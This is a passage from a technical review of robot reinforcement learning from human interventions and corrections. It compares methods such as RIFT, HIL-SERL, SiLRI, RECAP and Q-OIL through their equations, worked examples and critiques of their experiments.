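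The lander had a similar problem. Under the rules that covered only horizontal quantities, RIFT reached the landing area, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground. The stops didn't penalize a hard landing, so only the prior provided information about how to avoid one.

Pronovost and colleagues also give a condition for when a small update should help. They measure how poorly the agent's policy predicts an expert's actions and show that, to a first approximation, this error falls if

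$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,\big(\mu^{\pi}(s,a) - \mu^{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big) > 0$$

In other words, the stops should mostly affect things the agent does more often than the expert. Suppose the agent spends 30 percent of its time tailgating, the expert spends 5 percent, and the supervisor stops tailgating with probability 0.5. The sum is 0.125, so the update helps. Now suppose the supervisor also stops slow driving with probability 0.5, and the agent drives slowly 10 percent of the time and the expert 40 percent. This adds −0.15, which makes the total negative. The condition covers only small updates and does not guarantee that training ends with the expert's policy.

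### Experiments with simulated stops

All the interveners in the RIFT experiments were simulated. Some followed hand-written rules, and the others stopped the policy when its action was worse than the expert's by more than a threshold $B$, according to the expert's Q-function. For the lander, thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 gave low, medium and high information. The other environments were Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker. The prior policies were behavior clones of the expert with different levels of skill.

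RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF across the lander tests, and its advantage was greatest when the interventions were least informative. With a prior that succeeded about half the time, RIFT clearly outperformed both RLIF and the prior. Results in the other two environments were similar. However, the researchers chose the three thresholds by how well RLIF did under them, so "low information" partly means that RLIF does poorly. Their version of RLIF also learned only from stops, whereas the original's data included a person's driving and expert recordings.

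When stops came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99 percent of episodes, the same as without a delay, while RLIF fell from 62 percent to 1 percent. A late stop penalizes whatever the agent is doing at that moment, and RLIF has no prior to keep it to sensible actions in the meantime.

The next table shows success rates when stops were unreliable. The rate is per episode for false alarms and per step for misses.

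| Error rate | False alarms: RLIF | False alarms: RIFT | Misses: RLIF | Misses: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

Missed errors only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99 percent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step falls from 1 to 0.01, but an error that lasts 50 steps still has about a 39 percent chance of causing a stop. False alarms do more damage because they end the episode, so the agent gets no data on what would have come next. At a rate of 0.99, RIFT's lead over RLIF is well within the uncertainty.

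Both kinds of error are noise. Another test came closer to bias by using a rule that intervened based on vertical speed, even at speeds the expert itself used. RLIF again stayed away from the ground. RIFT landed, but it approached more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The overly strict supervisor did little harm here because the lander could still land safely at a lower speed. On a highway, a supervisor who objects to normal speeds could teach the car to drive dangerously slowly.

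Results were near their best over a range of $\omega$ spanning one to two orders of magnitude, so a designer only needs to set it to within a factor of about ten. Less informative stops called for a larger $\omega$. At $\omega = 100$, the policy stayed close to the prior and did not improve. With an untrained, random prior, even $\omega = 0.001$ made the result worse than using no prior.

Although a stop ends the episode, Pronovost and colleagues still count the estimated value of the next state, so the critic's target after a stop is $-1 + \gamma V(s')$ and not just $-1$. When they instead treated a stop like a crash, with no future value, and set the penalty for stops to zero, the agent still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Cutting off all later rewards was itself a penalty.

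RIFT's most instructive failure was with a prior trained from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, which it did not meaningfully improve. This prior landed successfully about half the time, much like the cloned prior that RIFT had clearly improved. However, it had learned only from the interventions, so staying close to it added no information about landing. The cloned priors were unskilled, but they were copied from an expert who was trying to land. A designer who checks only the prior's success rate would miss this difference.

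## SiLRI: deciding state by state how far to trust the human

RIFT uses the same number, $\omega$, in every state to weigh stops against a prior policy. Most systems that train real robots under human supervision also fix in advance how much a person's actions count relative to the reward. SiLRI sets this balance separately for each state and gives people more influence where they act consistently.

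### Balances fixed in advance

In HIL-SERL, the reward settles every conflict. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let an operator take over a robot arm with a 3D mouse. The program stores the operator's steps in two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for online experience, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from both, so human actions appear more often than their share of the robot's time would suggest. But the actor's loss has no imitation term:

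$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))\big]$$

The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$, with weight $\alpha$, only encourages exploration, so a correction can influence the policy only through the critic. If the correction leads to success, the critic gives it a higher value and the policy moves towards it.

HIL-SERL reached a 100 percent success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard, in most cases after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation baselines averaged 49.7 percent. When HIL-SERL was given 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48 percent for the memory card and zero for the dashboard, though a pan-flipping task still reached 100 percent.

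Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the value estimates early in training. Presumably the robot's earlier mistakes get credit for the human's success, as they did in HACO.

ConRFT has an explicit imitation term. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They train it with

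$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{BC} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{Q}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ is a behavior-cloning loss and $\mathcal{L}_{Q}$ is the negative of the critic's value. They typically lower $\beta$ and raise $\eta$ when the robot starts to practise, but keep some imitation so that the policy doesn't drift into unsafe movements. ConRFT succeeded in 96.3 percent of trials across eight tasks, compared with 65 percent for HG-DAgger. The weights are the same in every state, so they have the limitation described in the two-action example.

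The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives corrections a privileged status. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call their method RECAP. People label each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure at the end, so a value function trained on it predicts roughly how many steps remain. The advantage of an action compares that prediction with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

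$$A = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, predicts that 80 remain. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is now expected to finish ten steps sooner than first predicted. If the new estimate is 105, the advantage is −15. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive label as an input and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

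Human corrections always get the positive label, even if an operator fumbles and the advantage is −15. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, but later in the same paper they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a later adaptation for humanoid robots in shops, keeps the rule of giving corrections a positive signal regardless of their estimated advantage.

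In RECAP, training on data from the robots' own work more than doubled throughput (successful attempts per hour) at folding diverse laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every main task except diverse laundry. It is less clear how much the corrections contributed. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of training without any corrections raised throughput by 50 percent. Throughput on box assembly doubled after two rounds, each using 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions, but this result doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of data.

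### A limit that widens with disagreement

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, drop the assumption that every correction is good. They looked at 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a Chinese knot, a decorative piece of cord, on a hook. The operators' actions were similar when picking up the knot but varied in the parts that needed precision. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the robot should imitate people in states where their actions are similar and rely on reward in states where they vary.

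SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions) first trains a separate network on the demonstrations and interventions. For any state, this network predicts the mean human action $\mu_h(s)$ and the spread of human actions around it, $\sigma_h(s)$. The policy then has to maximize its expected return $J(\pi)$ within a limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\pi(s) - \mu_h(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma_h(s) \;\text{ for all } s$$

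The constant $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is overall. To enforce it, another network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s) \ge 0$ for each state, which serves as the imitation weight in the actor's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}\right]$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda(s)$ prevents states with a large multiplier from dominating training. It doesn't change which action is best in any one state. The critic learns from reward alone, as in HIL-SERL.

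Training raises the multiplier while

$$\|\pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\|^2 > 6\,\sigma_h(s) + 0.1$$

and lowers it otherwise. The 6 is the number of action dimensions, and the 0.1 loosens the limit a little. The multiplier's network learns at one hundredth of the speed of the others, because the multipliers can otherwise grow very large and destabilize the training.

### Two states, two multipliers

Suppose only one dimension of the robot's action matters, and it ranges from −1 to 1. In both states below, the mean human action is 0, but the critic's value is highest at 1 and falls by the squared distance from 1. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the loss is smallest at an action of $1/(1+\lambda)$.

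| | Picking up the knot | Hanging it on the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of human actions | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Squared distance allowed | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Distance allowed | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Multiplier after training | 0.58 | 0 |
| Robot's action | 0.63 | 1.00 |

When the robot picks up the knot, the action the critic rates highest is too far from what people do, so the multiplier rises until the robot's action is just within the limit. At the hook, the same action is allowed, so the multiplier falls towards zero.

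SiLRI's advantage over a fixed weight appears when the critic's preference is stronger. If the critic's value fell four times as fast, a constant weight of 0.5 would let the action move from 0.67 to 0.89, whereas SiLRI's multiplier would rise to about 2.3 and keep the action at 0.63. Where people act consistently, therefore, no reward, however large, can move the action beyond the limit.

The rule used in training separates the two states less sharply than the original constraint. With $\kappa = 6$, the constraint would allow distances of 0.3 and 1.8, a factor of six apart. The training rule compares a squared distance with a spread that is not squared, so it allows distances of 0.63 and 1.38, about a factor of two apart. Even if people always acted identically, the training rule would still allow the robot to deviate by 0.32.

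### Eight tasks on two robots

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on two robot arms. The tasks were moving bread, picking up a spoon, folding a rag, opening a cabinet, closing a trash bin, pushing a T-shaped block into place, hanging the Chinese knot and inserting a USB plug. Training started with 20 demonstrations per task and took 40 to 65 minutes. The reward was 10 for success and -0.05 for every other step. An attempt counted as successful only if nobody intervened.

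The operators loosely followed a set of guidelines. They performed the first three to five attempts themselves. After that, if the robot went badly off course, they were supposed to let the attempt continue until time ran out, and step in early only after the robot had gone wrong twice in the same place. This gives the critic examples of failure. It also means that the lack of an intervention doesn't necessarily mean the operator approves, so the data doesn't suit PVP or MEReQ, which assume that it does.

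SiLRI learned faster than the other methods that use reward. It reached about 90 percent success at opening the cabinet after 15 minutes, roughly 10 to 20 minutes before ConRFT and HIL-SERL. In the first ten minutes, however, HG-DAgger, which only imitates, did noticeably better than all of them. A plausible reason is that a distant reward has little effect early on. With SiLRI's discount factor of 0.97, a success 100 steps away adds less than 0.5 to the value of the current action, whereas an imitation loss directly guides the policy at every step.

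HG-DAgger's success rate at hanging the knot fell to 40 percent as clumsy interventions accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100 percent after an hour. SiLRI was also faster than the human operators at inserting the plug and closing the trash bin.

Each cell in the next table gives the success rate without disturbances, then the rate when the researchers moved the object while the robot was working. Each method had 15 disturbed trials per task, so one trial is worth about 7 percentage points.

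| Method | Trash bin | T-shaped block | Chinese knot | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% / 7% | 53% / 27% | 53% / 27% | 87% / 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% / 47% | 47% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% / 93% | 67% / 47% | 100% / 53% | 87% / 80% |

Practice helped most clearly with the trash bin, where HG-DAgger had learned the task almost perfectly in familiar positions but could hardly ever do it when the bin moved. SiLRI's lead with the disturbed T-shaped block is only three trials, which could easily be chance. Its failures with the knot mostly came from not closing the gripper, which a simple imitation rule controlled in SiLRI too.

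ConRFT scored zero on the knot task here, but in its own paper it succeeded in all 20 trials of a task with the same name, after 90 minutes of training instead of 65. Zhao and colleagues also say that earlier work used a workspace with less than 10 centimetres of movement, while theirs allowed up to 30 and left rotation unrestricted. The larger space most affects methods that depend on exploration.

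### Does the multiplier need to vary by state?

Zhao and colleagues removed or changed parts of SiLRI one at a time on the trash bin task. Without the reward term, performance dropped significantly. Without the imitation term, the robot eventually did about as well but took roughly 13 minutes longer. With a constant multiplier of 0.5, the robot could close the bin unaided after ten minutes, but its performance later fell as more imperfect interventions entered the data.

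An experiment in the ReF-HIL paper also suggests that permanent imitation can limit a robot's performance. Luo and colleagues added a constant imitation penalty to their method on a cable-routing task. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent without the penalty. A policy trained by imitation alone, using only human data, reached 65 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

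These experiments support relaxing the imitation term over time, but they don't show that it has to vary by state. In the cabinet task, SiLRI's average multiplier rose above 1 at first and later settled around 0.3. A single multiplier that followed the same curve in every state might also have avoided the later decline. Zhao and colleagues plot only averages over whole batches, so we can't tell whether the multiplier was higher in states where people acted consistently. Comparing SiLRI with a single multiplier that adapts over time would test whether varying it by state helps.

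The test of data quality has a similar limitation. Two operators each trained one robot with each method. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, and the unskilled operator needed 125. SiLRI averaged about 74 percent success between minutes 50 and 60. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent at the end, with a lower confidence bound as low as 40 percent. Each average covers only two runs, one per operator. The unskilled operator was slower and more error-prone but not consistently wrong in one direction, so the test also doesn't cover that kind of error.

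In the ReF-HIL paper, Luo and colleagues adapted the public code of SiLRI and the other methods to their own robot and found a different ranking.

| Method | T-shaped block | Bottle cap | Gear | Plug | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 86.7% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 5% | 5% |
| HIL-SERL | 16.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SiLRI | 55% | 36.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| ReF-HIL | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91.7% | 95% |

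SiLRI again did better than HIL-SERL on every task where either had any success, but pure imitation beat SiLRI on every task. HIL-SERL succeeded every time in its own paper but almost never succeeded here. The workspace, the training time and the operator seem to matter about as much as the algorithm, and in each of these papers the new method performs best.

### Consistency is not correctness

SiLRI measures noise in human actions but can't detect bias. Suppose the right action in the earlier example is 1, as the critic estimates. If people's actions vary widely around 0, the robot can choose 1, but if everyone mistakenly chooses 0, the spread is small and the robot stops at 0.63 or below. More demonstrations of the same mistake wouldn't help, because the spread would stay small. A driver who always brakes at the same late moment would therefore influence the robot more than one who brakes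 sensibly but at varying distances.

A large spread doesn't necessarily mean that people are unreliable, either. Drivers may leave anywhere from 25 to 60 metres behind a truck and still all agree that 8 metres is too close. SiLRI can't represent this agreement on a minimum. Given a wide spread around an average of perhaps 40 metres, it relaxes the limit in both directions, so a reward for speed could lead the car to tailgate.

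The estimate of the spread is uncertain. In states that only the robot has visited, the network has no human actions to compare and has to extrapolate from other states. Zhao and colleagues also found that the predicted spread can shrink to extremely low values if the network trains too much, so they update the network only when new human data arrives. The spread, and therefore the strictness of the limit, depends partly on this training schedule.

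An older method judges human feedback by its results. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, study robots that receive praise or criticism for their actions. Their algorithm, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any attempt that included a given action in a given state. The trust in praise for that action is

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

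where $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of these records. For criticism, the trust is $1-t$. If the records range from −100 to 100, and the best attempt with a praised action scored −90, the praise gets a trust of 0.05. In one version of the algorithm, this is low enough for REPaIR to turn the praise into criticism. Feedback with a trust of at least 0.35 stays as it is, and REPaIR ignores anything in between.

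Unlike SiLRI, REPaIR can detect a person who always makes the same mistake in the same state. In a simulated sorting task, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct feedback across six levels, from 0 to 100 percent. REPaIR matched or outperformed more than half of the fixed trust settings they tried at five or all six levels, depending on the underlying algorithm.

But like the Q-filter, REPaIR requires a correct reward. If the reward favors tailgating, REPaIR may ignore or even reverse a passenger's praise for easing off. SiLRI would keep the car close to what people do as long as they do it consistently, so it offers some protection against a biased reward, although none of its experiments tested this.

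### Correcting the reward as well as the action

On a real robot, even a reward for finishing the task is usually a proxy. In HIL-SERL and SiLRI, it comes from a classifier that predicts from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. HIL-SERL typically trains the classifier on 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect, and reports an accuracy above 95 percent.

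Even a low error rate matters, because the classifier judges every step. If it mistook failure for success in 1 percent of steps, and these errors were independent, 63 percent of failed 100-step attempts would include at least one false success. In SiLRI, such an error ends the attempt with a reward of 10. Missing real successes also harms learning, because the robot gets no reward for succeeding.

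Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the robot can learn to produce them. Suppose a USB plug that merely rests against the port looks inserted on camera. The robot gets 10 points for stopping there. Pushing the plug fully in would take three more steps and be worth only about 9.0, after discounting and the cost of each step. An operator can take over and push the plug in, but an accurate critic would still assign resting a higher value. SiLRI might not enforce the correction either. Inserting a plug requires precision, so people's actions are likely to vary and the limit is likely to be loose. A nearly inserted plug also looks much like an inserted one, so SiLRI may rely most on the reward in the states where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

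The HIL-SERL team collects extra examples of such errors when necessary. Zhao and colleagues let the operator correct the classifier throughout training by pressing a foot pedal. Each corrected label goes into a separate buffer, and the program retrains the classifier. In the example, resting the plug against the port would then give a reward of −0.05 instead of 10, and the preference for stopping there would disappear.

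Relabeling success gives people a second way to correct a proxy reward. A takeover shows what to do in one state, while a corrected success label changes the reward in every state that the classifier treats as similar. MEReQ also changes the reward, but it infers the change from people's actions. Relabeling is closer to the comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting, which stopped agents from exploiting a learned reward.

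Zhao and colleagues consider a precise classifier crucial, but they don't measure how much the relabeling contributes. They also don't say whether a corrected label changes rewards already in the replay buffer. If it doesn't, the critic keeps training on old transitions in which resting the plug earned 10 points.

RECAP provides better evidence that changing the definition of success can change behavior. Its starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues adopted a stricter standard that counted this as a failure and trained for two rounds of 600 attempts, without takeovers or new demonstrations. The robot then succeeded in 97 percent of attempts.

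However, a success label can only record whether the result is acceptable. An operator who wants the robot to handle the plug more gently would have to label rough insertions as failures, and the classifier could learn the distinction only if the roughness was visible in its images.

Relabeling also makes the two signals less independent, because the same operator may both provide the actions and correct the reward. An operator who thinks a half-inserted plug is fully in will stop pushing there during a takeover and also confirm the result as a success.

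## Q-OIL: how people really intervene, and corrections as a bonus

A simulated labeler tests a method only under the programmer's assumptions about when people step in and how good their corrections are. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked these assumptions by recording people at work. They then designed Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), which uses corrections mainly as hints about where to explore.

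### What eight supervisors did

Eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control.

To judge these actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and its value functions $Q^*$ and $V^*$. The only reward was for success, so a state $d$ steps from success has a value of about $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.82 at 20 steps and 0.67 at 40.

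The researchers first checked whether single bad actions prompted people to intervene. In each state, they divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the reference policy's action. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. They then measured recent progress, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, and found that for every participant it was lower before takeovers than at other times. People seem to have intervened after the robot had stalled or regressed for a while.

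The study's protocol may have encouraged this. It says participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or "making insufficient progress". If the instructions to participants used similar words, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

The measure of quality compares the number of steps to success after an action with the number after the best action:

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

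If the best action leads to success in 20 steps and the person's action leads to it in 30, the score is 1.5. Corrections averaged 3.16, and full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91. In 83 percent of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30 percent the robot ended up farther from success. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant.

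An average of 3.16 is surprisingly high for single actions. With success 20 steps away, it would mean one movement added 43 steps. Dropping an object could cause such a delay, but the robot could undo most small movements in a step or two. A few extreme cases or errors in the learned values may account for part of the average, especially because people intervene in awkward states that a competent reference policy seldom visits.

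The trained robots also chose different actions from the people who had corrected them. In the states where people had intervened, the final policy's action had a $Q^*$ value at least as high as the person's. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, because people and trained policies both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. But two equally good grasps should have about the same value. Either people's actions were slower, or $Q^*$ is too low for a strategy that the reference policy rarely uses.

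### Late corrections in other studies

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed a much larger set of corrections, 3,585 in total. They came from 120 people who watched a robot arm put shapes into matching holes and physically pushed it when they saw fit. Many waited until the movement was nearly over.

Wang and colleagues predicted when people would intervene more accurately from seven features of the robot's motion than from a single measure of path efficiency. They conclude that people react to the history of a movement, not just its current state. However, both models received the whole sequence, so the comparison shows only that several features matter. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most predictions. This doesn't contradict the finding on stalls, because a robot can stall at any distance from the goal.

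People also tended to intervene earlier when the robot seemed competent, sometimes unnecessarily, according to Wang and colleagues. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which collected these corrections, started from the opposite expectation, that people would trust a competent robot until it was too late to correct it.

Late corrections are less useful because they show how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model a supervisor who adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. They trained HG-DAgger to make a humanoid figure walk, using equally large sets of corrections from a simulated expert. The figure earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

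In Zhu and colleagues' highway simulator, human drivers sometimes reacted too late or waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers asked the drivers to grade each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). Their method learns a cost function from these grades, assuming that driving that led to a takeover was worse than driving that didn't, provided the driver was at least as tolerant in the first case. The resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 percent of drives, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. The grades evidently help, since replacing them with the tolerance the researchers had asked for raised the figure to 58 percent.

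### A simulated person who reacts to progress

From their recordings, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a progress-aware model of when people intervene. At every step, the model compares the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps, as measured by $V^*$, with a threshold $\delta$. They chose $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$. The simulated person intervenes with probability 0.60 when progress is below the threshold and 0.38 when it is above.

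Because the threshold is negative, the model counts a robot as stalled only when its value falls far enough. A robot that hovers over an object for nine steps has a progress of zero, so it doesn't count as stalled. A fall in value from 0.80 to 0.64 does count, and corresponds to being about 22 steps farther from success. The model therefore detects something closer to dropping the object than to hesitating.

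The model predicts individual interventions only modestly well. It finds 61 percent of them, but only 17.5 percent of the interventions it predicts are real. A rule that reacts to single bad actions finds 45 percent, with 11 percent of its predictions correct. Guessing at random, at the rate people actually intervene, scores about 8 percent on both measures. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe these as results on held-out human data, but they also say that they tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on held-out human data, and they don't mention a third set. The scores may therefore be somewhat too high. Because they tuned only two numbers, the larger uncertainty is probably whether the same settings would suit other people.

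A separate test asked whether the model would rank learning algorithms as real people do. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and simulated supervisors then did the same. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and $n$ is the number of algorithms. The progress-aware model reproduced the human ranking exactly, for a correlation of 1.0. Two random rankings of six algorithms would agree this well only once in 720 tries. But the human ranking is itself uncertain, with four people behind it, and two of the six algorithms were versions of Q-OIL. If two neighboring algorithms had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.94.

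The ranking of methods changed with the simulated supervisor. HG-DAgger benefited from a supervisor who reacted to single bad actions, while HIL-SERL did better with random interventions. This is a problem for much of the evidence on learning from interventions. The simulated experts for RLIF and many of those for RIFT decided when to intervene by comparing one action with another, and MEReQ's highway expert took over after two steps of disagreement. Such experiments can show that a method works when the supervisor corrects promptly, but the methods may rank differently with people.

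The human data also strengthen the earlier doubt about ICoPro's simulated labeler, which never missed what it considered the costliest mistake in a segment.

### MILE: weighing the effort of stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision as a comparison between two actions. The person doesn't know what the robot is about to do, so they compare the value of their own action $a^h$ with the average value of what they expect from the robot:

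$$P(\text{intervention} \mid s, a^h) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a^h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a driver values braking at 12.0 and expects the car to keep its speed, which they value at 11.0. The probability that they take over is 69 percent if the effort is 0.5 and 16 percent if it is 2.

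In this model, not intervening is also informative, because it means the person probably expected the policy to choose an action about as good as their own, or one not bad enough to justify the effort of intervening. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already used the absence of interventions as feedback, but it didn't model how the person decides whether to intervene. MILE trains one network for the policy and another for the mental model, so that together they predict both when people intervened and what they did. It needs no reward because it assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action reflects that action's value, so differences in log-probability can replace differences in $Q$.

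In simulation, MILE matched or outperformed every method it was compared with, but the simulated people followed MILE's own model of intervention, which gave it an advantage. A test on a real robot arm is better evidence. A person supervised the arm as it tried to put a block through a tight hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, MILE succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural classifier.

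Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, although in simulation they included the previous three steps in that state. If a robot keeps repeating a useless movement, MILE's predicted probability of a takeover is about the same on the twentieth repetition as on the fifth, whereas a person who is losing patience becomes more likely to take over.

### A bonus and two critics

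Q-OIL adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for every step under human control. Training a single critic on the task reward plus the bonus, the simplest approach, would propagate the bonus through the Bellman targets to the robot actions that caused the human to take over.

Suppose a robot is about to pick up a pen. A good grasp completes the task at once and earns 1 point. A fumble leads to a second state, where a person takes over, moves the arm to a third state, and completes the task from there, also for 1 point. The bonus is 0.1, the discount is 0.99, and the robot has learned to copy the person in the second and third states.

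| Action | Task reward only | One critic with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in state 3 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Correction in state 2 | 0.990 | 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.100 = 1.189 | 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.000 = 1.090 |
| Fumble in state 1 | 0.980 | 0.99 × 1.189 = 1.177 | 0.99 × 0.990 = 0.980 |
| Good grasp in state 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The single critic assigns a value of 1.177 to the fumble and 1.000 to the good grasp, so the robot learns to fumble. In this example, any bonus above about 0.01 has that effect. The same incentive made HACO's car drive at the edge of the road.

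Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic trains on the task reward alone, and the optimistic critic also receives the bonus. Both use the task critic to estimate the value of the next state:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state. Each bonus therefore raises only the value of the corrected action itself. The policy is trained to choose actions that the optimistic critic values highly, plus a small imitation term:

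$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,\pi(s))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human steps}}\big[\log \pi(a^h|s)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Tests support using separate critics. In three simulated tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. On a small grid, the single critic spread the bonus over all the visited squares, and the agent got stuck.

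### Does the bias disappear?

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself. Training draws uniformly from all stored steps, so as people stop intervening, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of the data and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic.

But the share falls slowly. If people controlled 20,000 of the first 100,000 steps, the robot would need another 100,000 steps on its own to halve it. The share is also an average over all states. If only people have taken an action in some state, every stored example of it there includes the bonus, however much the robot practises elsewhere. The average bonus there shrinks only if the robot tries the action itself, which adds examples without the bonus. A misleading bonus may lead the robot to try the action, so the bias should gradually fade in states the robot keeps visiting.

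The imitation term has no such correction. Its average covers only human steps, so its weight stays at 0.1 even if nobody intervenes again. Suppose the bonus has faded, and the person's action in some state is worth $\Delta$ less than the best one. If the policy chooses the person's action with probability $p$, and the state is equally common in both sets of data, the objective in this state is $-\Delta p + \lambda \log p$ plus a constant. It is highest at

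$$p = \min(1,\; \lambda/\Delta)$$

The policy still follows the person half the time when $\Delta = 0.2$, and always does when $\Delta$ is 0.1 or less. A ten-step detour reduces the discounted return by less than 0.1 when success gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99, so the robot could keep copying such a detour indefinitely.

The argument about fading applies only to the critics, and it is more convincing for the version without imitation. But with human supervisors, the imitation term made learning faster and more consistent on the longer of two tasks. Phasing the term out could keep that benefit and remove most of the permanent bias, though Teegavarapu and colleagues don't test this.

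### From simulated arms to two real ones

In simulations with the progress-aware model as supervisor, Q-OIL learned faster and succeeded more often than the competing methods. Its lead was largest when the corrections came from weak policies. With a perfect corrector, most methods did well and pure imitation was competitive.

In the test with four participants, each person worked with six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Training lasted only 8,000 or 12,000 steps. Q-OIL again had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections, and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time available. HIL-SERL can succeed with more training, so these results mainly reflect learning speed.

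One person then supervised a real robot arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, and the person had to do almost 30 percent less work. The final tests had only 10 or 20 trials per task, so a 10-point lead is a difference of one or two trials.

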